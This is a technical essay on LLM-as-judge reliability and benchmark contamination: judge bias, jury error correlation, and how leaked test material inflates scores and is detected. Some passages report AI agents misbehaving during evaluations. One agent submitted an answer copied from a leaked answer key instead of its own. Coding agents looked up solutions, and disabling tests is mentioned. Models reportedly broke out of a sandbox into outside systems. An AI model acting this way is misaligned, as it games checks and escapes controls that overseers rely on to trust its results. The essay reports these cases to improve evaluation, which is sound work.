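Kappa can be very low when nearly everything passes. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because chance alone would produce 86% agreement. When the researchers altered the data to balance passes and failures, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77.

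The low value still reflects a real problem, since the vets agreed on only one of the eight eyes that either of them failed. Some studies, such as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), report an adjusted kappa instead, equal to 2p_o − 1. But if people pass 95% of responses, a judge that passes every response scores 0.9 on this measure. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for good and bad responses is safer.

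*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses Youden's J, which for a pass/fail judge is the share of good responses it passes minus the share of bad responses it passes. A judge that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.6. If it makes errors at the same rates on two models, it would shrink a true gap of ten points between them to six. A judge that passes every response has a J of 0 and would show no gap.

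In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and is right 85% of the time, while judge B has a J of 0.49 and is right 90% of the time. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never reported a violation would be right 92% of the time. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A, but its extra false alarms add noise. By the ordinary standard-error formula, the two judges would need about the same number of responses to detect a given difference between models.

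### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges with reference labels, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 33 to 41 points for every judge.

Chance probably explains only part of this gap, although the paper gives it as the explanation. An MT-Bench comparison can end in a win for either answer or a tie. If these three outcomes were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap may come from how the judges handle ties.

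The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, and JudgeBench measures whether the judge picks the correct answer. The paper's tables show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although its abstract reports shifts of up to 14. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were less than 0.01 apart on average, so their exact ranks mean little. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for the best judge, and that gap is much too large to be noise.

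The table shows four of the judges. Repeat reliability measures how consistently a judge grades the same items, and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change with answer order, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.88 |

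Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and one of the least accurate. The paper also measures position bias as the distance between 50% and the first answer's share of wins, which is 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a judge always picks a winner, that distance can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Ties or a different formula must have raised both values, so the percentages in the table are better evidence of the bias.

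### Finding errors that repeat

Swapping the order of two answers tests a judge without human labels. The better answer stays the same, so a judge whose verdict changes must be wrong at least once, unless the answers are equally good. Some verdicts also change when the judge sees the same prompt again (self-noise). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore subtracts the share that change on a repeat from the share that change after a swap. If 12% change after a swap and 5% on a repeat, about 7% of verdicts change because of the order.

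In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of two summaries of similar length reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could change which position the judge favoured.

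A judge that grades consistently on one task can also be strongly biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's repeated gradings, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one.

Verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped are more likely to be correct, but many are still wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), stable verdicts matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for verdicts that changed. Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "equal" and adding a reflection step. That improvement should be checked against known answers, because a judge that always answered "equal" would have no order effects.

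Length bias is harder to test for, because a longer answer may be better. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. The shorter versions may also have differed in content, so the drop may not be due to bias alone. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of its 21 judges, but it didn't test whether padding an answer would change the verdict.

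Lukassen and colleagues also changed the style of answers. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These were more consistent than ordinary AI judges from 2026, but also more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. They added padding and fake citations to the better answer in some tests and to the worse one in others. Testing both matters because a judge that marks down padded answers would look unbiased if only the worse answer were padded.

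Planting responses of known quality shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If it passes 95 of 100 good responses and 40 of 100 deliberately damaged ones, its J is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The damaged ones are especially important because judges are often too lenient. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, two people and a judge labelled individual facts. When the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the criterion.

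Evaluators can also grade the same responses with a judge from another company. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used two such judges. If the judges rank the models differently, the result depends on the judge, but judges that agree may still share a bias.

### What happens when the judge changes

A new judge can change a score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are good. A judge that passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones gives the model a score of 61%. A new judge that passes the same share of good responses but 25% of bad ones gives it 67%.

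Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether larger or newer judges are more accurate. They ran four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets, and made 18 statistical comparisons between neighbouring versions. Only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No judge was best on every dataset.

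The stronger judges were still biased, though less so. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% from the latest MiniMax release.

Two judges with the same accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right 85% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 30% of pass/fail verdicts. When evaluators change the judge, they should grade the same saved responses with both versions and report both scores. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a change in score came from the model rather than the judge.

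### Diagnosing a judge with item response theory

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate several reasons a judge's ratings might be unreliable. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then used a version of the item response model to estimate each response's hidden quality and how each set of instructions turned that quality into a rating.

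If trivial rewording of the prompt changes how the ratings behave, the judge is sensitive to the prompt. If the quality estimates are very uncertain even with the same wording, the judge can't measure that quality well. For example, in one test of whether conversations were understandable, only about a third to a half of the variance in most judges' estimates reflected differences in quality.

The researchers then compared the judges' quality estimates with human scores. On summary coherence, the estimates rose with the human scores but on a different scale, which rescaling might correct. On one test of image quality, the estimates sometimes fell as human scores rose. Rescaling can't fix that, because the judges seem to be measuring something else.

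The comparison with people is essential because the model estimates quality from the judge's own ratings. A judge that always rewards length would look reliable under all four versions of the instructions, and the model would count length as quality.

### How far people agree

Human labels are also imperfect. Zarei and colleagues cite a study in which people scored identical summaries inconsistently. Experts disagree with one another too. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

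Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.54 between two people on one labelling task, and 0.52 between its judge and a person. The judge's figure would look mediocre on its own, but it is close to that ceiling.

The real ceiling on a judge's agreement with people can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose two people each label 90% of responses correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Agreement between people therefore shows what to expect from a judge as accurate as one person.

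Yang and colleagues measured the human level of agreement on two datasets. On PandaLM, people had a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge had 0.75, so the judge had room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, people had 0.56 and the best judge had 0.62, which is the more impressive judge score because it exceeds the human level. To measure the human level, at least two people should label the same responses independently, and each should relabel some of them later.

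### Why juries add less than their number suggests

Combining several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The paper compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

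If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would count as only about 2.6.

The jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time; that rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

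Some of these errors may reflect a different reading of the task, because people often disagree about such sentences. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where the answers are more definite. The nine judges were worth 2.0 votes there, and their majority vote scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Without labelled examples, an evaluator can't know which judge is best, so a jury may still be safer than picking one at random.

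Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent similar errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Repeated votes from one judge can be even less useful. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on one dataset only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Planted errors can show how strongly a jury's agreement supports its verdict. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses false factual claims to find errors that several judges miss together. If three judges each accept 20% of these claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same false claim only 0.8% of the time. If all three instead accept the same false claim 12% of the time, their unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than three independent votes would be.

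## Contamination: how test material reaches a model and what it adds to a score

Contamination is a model's exposure to test items, or equivalent material, before or during the test. Perfect grading doesn't correct for it, because a model that copies its answer from the answer key still gets full marks.

### What reaches the model, and when

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping test questions private prevents only the most direct kind of contamination. They classify contamination by which precautions fail to stop it.

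| What reaches the model | Example | Does secrecy prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with or without its answer | A benchmark's data file on a public website | Yes |
| A reworded or translated copy | A test question paraphrased on a forum | Yes |
| The source of the question | The published case report behind a private medical question | No |
| The outcome that the question asks about | News of a discovery that the model is supposed to predict | No |
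| Many problems of the same pattern | Word problems that differ only in names and numbers | No |

Test material can reach a model at several stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses huge amounts of web text, which may include published benchmarks. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so a question and its final answer are enough to teach it a test item. An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test.

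### Studying, practising the format and a hard case

Angulo and colleagues count a model's earlier access to material as contamination when it lets the model reach its score by some means other than the ability claimed. By this definition, memorising the answer key to a pharmacology test is contamination, but learning about drugs from pharmacology textbooks is not, because that knowledge is what the test is meant to measure.

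Training a model on a benchmark's format, such as putting the final answer in a box, can raise its score without revealing any answers. The gain carries over to new questions in the same format, but it can make a comparison unfair if only one of the models has had the practice. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every model the same examples of the format.

Textbook exercises can be harder to classify. Suppose a test includes a problem about how long a 160-litre bath takes to fill if the tap adds 12 litres a minute and the drain removes 4. A textbook in the training data has an exercise about how long a warehouse with room for 600 crates takes to fill if it receives 50 a day and ships 30. Both problems require subtracting the outgoing rate from the incoming rate and dividing the capacity by the result.

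The exercise is ordinary study if the score is meant to show that a model can solve problems of this type. But it undermines a score meant to show that a model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem, because the model may only have had to recall the method.

Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing harmless changes before the test, such as new names or numbers, and reporting scores on both the original and altered items. A drop too large to attribute to chance would suggest that the model relied on familiar details. But a model that had learned the method from the warehouse exercise would pass the altered bath question too, so this check can't show whether the exercise raised its score.

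### How much exposure adds to a score

If a model has seen a share c of the items, and exposure raises its accuracy on them from a to b, its score is

s = a + c(b − a)

If a model has seen 20% of a benchmark's items and exposure lifts its accuracy on them from 60% to 90%, it scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 66% instead of 60%. This assumes that the seen items are as hard as the rest. On a 500-item benchmark, that six-point error is almost three standard errors.

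Another model that has seen none of the items and scores 64% would rank below this one, although it is four points better on unfamiliar items.

A large leak can also add very little to a score. A model that would score 97% without the leak can gain at most three points, even if it has seen every item. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination of 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models were generally much more accurate on contaminated questions in two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but the effect on MMLU was small.

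In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly by training small models from scratch with known numbers of copies of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest model, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their largest, which has 1.6 billion.

| Model | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
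|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

When trained on 12 copies of the test material, the small model outscores an uncontaminated model 13 times its size. Contamination also distorts the comparison when both models are trained on the same number of copies. At 12 copies, the larger model's lead grows from 10 points to 25 because it memorises more. At 144 copies, both models score near the maximum and the gap disappears.

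### Copies of the MATH test set

A multiple-choice test only requires the model to assign the right option a higher probability than the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test that requires the model to write out a solution. They used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the whole test set, with a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

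Models trained on up to ten copies of the test set scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. A few copies on the web would not make up such a large share. But in Bordt and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, only four copies added 6 to 16 points.

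Solution length explains part of the difference. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token of a memorised solution, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Random sampling makes such errors more common. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

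The contaminated models had memorized the text of the solutions without learning how to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero at every model size.

Smaller amounts of test material had an effect that did not show in the scores. The researchers detected it by measuring loss, which is lower when a model gives the official solution a higher probability. In almost all the models, a single copy of the test set pushed the loss below the level they estimate an uncontaminated model would reach with unlimited training. That estimate is extrapolated a long way from five small models, so the exact level is doubtful.

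Further training changed the effect in two ways:

- **More fresh text.** Training for up to 16 times as long on new text reduced the loss of clean models on the test set, but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because it diluted the copies.
- **Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems.** This reduced the loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised that of models that had seen more. On problems with altered numbers, it reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were therefore learning some mathematics while they lost the memorised solutions, and a worse test result after clean fine-tuning can be a sign of recovery.

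Uncontaminated models of this size can solve almost no MATH problems, so the experiment can't show how memorization and ability combine. A much stronger model might be able to solve a problem with only a partly memorized solution as a hint.

### Do large training runs forget the test?

The effect of fresh text supports the argument that a few leaked copies hardly matter in a large training run. A common guideline, called Chinchilla after the model it was introduced with, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models train on more than ten times that many.

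Bordt and colleagues found that seeing 12 copies of each test question gave their smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but no detectable advantage at 15 times that amount. In another run, they inserted all the copies early. After five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the model had no advantage left, even on questions it had seen 144 times.

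They also added four copies each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

One cause is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, the share of an early update that survives T further steps is about

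w = (1 − γλ)^T

If γλ is 0.00003, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, the models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This doesn't rule out contamination, since the leaked test material could have been in the other 90%.

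Leaked questions may also be scattered throughout the data, and evenly spaced copies were the hardest to forget. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, with copies spread across the whole run. Four copies added about one point to the score, but 144 copies still added 19. Forgetting also depends on new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage from leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

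The advantage a model gains from contamination can disappear with further pretraining and return after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, into the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. By the end of that pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then gave both groups the same clean post-training, and in nearly every case the contaminated models moved ahead by two to four points.

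For a single model, a gap of that size on GSM8K is only one or two standard errors, so the consistency across models is better evidence that the information had survived.

After fine-tuning on example answers, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two other benchmarks, GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of real learning. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K's, and HumanEval is a more independent check.

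The forgetting experiments also cover leaks during pretraining, after which a model may train on a lot of new text, while much less training follows a leak during fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that contaminated fine-tuning raised scores across six benchmarks by an average of 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did, and that later reinforcement learning did not make the models forget.

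### Semantic duplicates

Dilution works when the number of copies stays fixed while the training data grows, but some equivalent material grows with the data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, which are training texts that match a test item in content but not in wording. In the paper, a text counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The warehouse exercise is therefore a semantic duplicate of the bath question.

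They searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train it on. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, in three steps:

1. Software turned every training text and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. For each test item, the researchers selected candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings. They took either the closest 100 from each dataset or a random 100.
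3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it flagged.

One MBPP item is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The search found a training text with a function that does this by a different method.

| Benchmark | Type of item | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every item |
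| CodeForces | Programming contest problems | Semantic duplicates of 76% of items |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of items, and a few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | No duplicates |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. Standard filters, which mostly look for shared strings of text, removed at most 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

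Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their first judge missed some duplicates. But false matches would raise the figures. In a human-checked sample, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Even if both judges wrongly flagged only 1%, a set of 100 non-duplicates would have a 63% chance of containing at least one false match, so the CodeForces figure could be too high. The MBPP figure is less vulnerable to false matches, because about 40% of the close matches there were duplicates. It also reflects how ordinary the exercises are, since almost any large collection of Python code will include code that flattens a list.

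The researchers measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of half of each benchmark and testing it on both halves. They also tested it on related benchmarks: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The ranges cover several ways of writing the duplicates.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Related benchmark, before and after |
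|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

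The model improved by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but hardly at all on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gains spread to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates produced no comparable gain.

The evidence that the gains stay within one benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not show up there, and ARC-Challenge tests science rather than logic puzzles. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, more than it raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP, so the model seems to have become better at programming in general. Part of the improvement may also come from imitating a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote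 the worked answers for the training examples and a better teacher model produced larger gains.

The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the clean version's score fell late in training. MuSR had no duplicates in the real data, so the experiment shows what this rate of duplication could do, not that published MuSR scores are inflated.

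These results make cheating hard to distinguish from learning. The fine-tuned model solved MuSR items it had never seen, so it had not just memorised answers. Comparing scores on seen and fresh items normally exposes contamination, but here the two scores were almost the same (87.9% and 87.3%). A developer who wants a model to solve this kind of puzzle could fairly call the training a success, but the same score would mislead someone who reads MuSR as a measure of general reasoning.

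Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model trained on every common type of task might be just as useful in practice, but they want developers who take this approach to say so. They also recommend publishing each score next to one from a related benchmark on which the model does much better than chance.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web can find a test's answers while taking it, even if it hasn't seen the test before. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. On about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark and its answers from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. One agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

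When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that figure is in percentage points rather than a relative drop, the leak added about half a point to the total score. That is less than the standard error on 2,500 questions, but it could still change which of two closely matched agents ranks higher. The size of the leak depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

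Older tests are more exposed. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical benchmarks, whose questions often appear on exam-preparation websites. Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent, found the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA questions while searching, and got about 95% of those questions right. Finding a question's text without its answer did not consistently help.

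Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated an agent's score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, and its score on those for which no suspicious web address came up, 20.8%. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would otherwise have missed all three, the leak added only about two percentage points, unless the detector overlooked other cases.

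Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so those pages could have added very little to its score.

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to remove the leak and rerun the affected questions. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaked pages blocked, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost four times as much. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that only five of 11 flagged answers remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

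Coding and security agents can find solutions too. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe agents that looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. They call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, such as disabling a test. In CAISI's records, solution contamination produced at least 0.1% of results on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the other models it examined.

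The effect is much larger when evaluators ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. They often restrict its search to pages from before the event, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that for 41% of questions, Google's date filter still let through a page that directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did so for 55%. One reason is that websites update old articles without changing their dates.

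With the leaky pages, a model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Without leaks, the score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, so almost all of the model's apparent skill had come from the leaks.

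Cutting off the internet prevents most of these leaks, but an agent may be able to break out of its isolated environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models did so during a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. This kind of contamination depends on what an agent does during a run, so benchmark makers cannot rule it out in advance, and evaluators have to check each run.

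## How contamination is detected, and how often the detectors err

A leak during a test leaves traces in the record of the run, such as the address of a page the agent opened. Leaks during training are harder for outsiders to trace. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look in the model itself for signs that it was trained on test material. The methods below run from those that need the training data to those that need only the model's answers.

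### Searching the training data

The simplest way to detect contamination is to split each test item into overlapping sequences of words, known as n-grams, and search for them in the training data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an item is suspicious if matching eight-word sequences cover more than 80% of it.

A 30-word question contains 23 eight-word sequences. Suppose a website copies the question but changes one word in the middle, so that eight of the sequences no longer match. If coverage means the share of sequences that match, it is 15 of 23, or 65%. If it means the share of words that lie in some matching sequence, it is 29 of 30, or 97%. Whether the copy meets the 80% rule therefore depends on the definition. Changing every eighth word would leave no matching sequences, so coverage would be zero under both definitions.

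A match proves that the training data contains the matched text, but not that it contains the question and its answer. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions are absent. If a search finds no match, the training data may still contain a paraphrase or translation of the test, or a copy in a part that nobody searched. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) lists translation among the forms that surface matching tends to miss.

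Searching by meaning catches some of these. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a family of small language models whose developers searched the pretraining data for shared five-word sequences, giving more weight to rare ones, and compared the embeddings of fine-tuning examples with those of test questions. They counted an example only if it had the same meaning as the test item and asked for the same thing, and they excluded related questions written independently. The definition of a semantic duplicate is broader and can include an independent exercise, so training data could pass the developers' rule and still count as contaminated under that definition.

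### Using the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in its training data. Membership tests use these probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in that data.

Min-K%, a well-known example, averages the logarithms of the lowest k% of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. This leaves out the easy tokens, which are predictable in any text. If a question has ten tokens and k is 20, only the two least likely count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.3. If training has raised them to 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4, which suggests that the question was in the training data.

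Some texts, such as questions made of stock phrases, are predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on them. Related methods try to correct for this. One compares the model's probabilities for the text with its probabilities for slightly altered copies, and another compares them with those of a reference model.

A high detection score on one item is weak evidence that the model saw it in training. A high average over many items is stronger evidence, provided that similar items the model has never seen score lower. A low score doesn't rule out exposure, since a few copies in a huge training set may barely change the model's probabilities. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* cites evidence that these scores become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

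### Testing the order of the items

Oren and colleagues found a way to limit false alarms without clean items for comparison. The order of the questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the published file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which question follows which.

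The tester joins all the items into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model gives it. Then the tester shuffles the items m times and records the probability of each shuffled text. If b of the shuffled texts have a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles beat the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A model that had never seen the file would produce a value this low only 3% of the time. If no shuffle beats the published order, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles. A p-value of one in 100 billion would require about 100 billion shuffles.

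A second version of the test avoids this limit. It divides the file into about 50 blocks and shuffles the items only within each block. For each block, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. These differences should average zero if the model hasn't seen the file. If they average 0.8 over 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 2, the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.003.

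Oren and colleagues checked the test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each copied between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets with ten or more copies, with p-values of at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but none of the three sets with a single copy. In a further experiment, detection became possible at around four copies. That threshold is high, because four copies were enough to add 6 to 16 points to multiple-choice scores in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues.

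The researchers then applied the test to four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and eight benchmarks. Apart from weak signs of exposure to MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science test ARC. Across 31 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, and Oren and colleagues advise caution about this result.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test but found contamination, at a threshold of 0.001, in every model except the base version of Gemma. Some of this contamination may be real, but the test gives false alarms when the published order isn't arbitrary. For instance, a file may keep all the questions about one passage together, which makes that order more predictable to any model. Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU and excluded 14 of its 57 files because the test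 flagged models that could not have seen them, including GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark.

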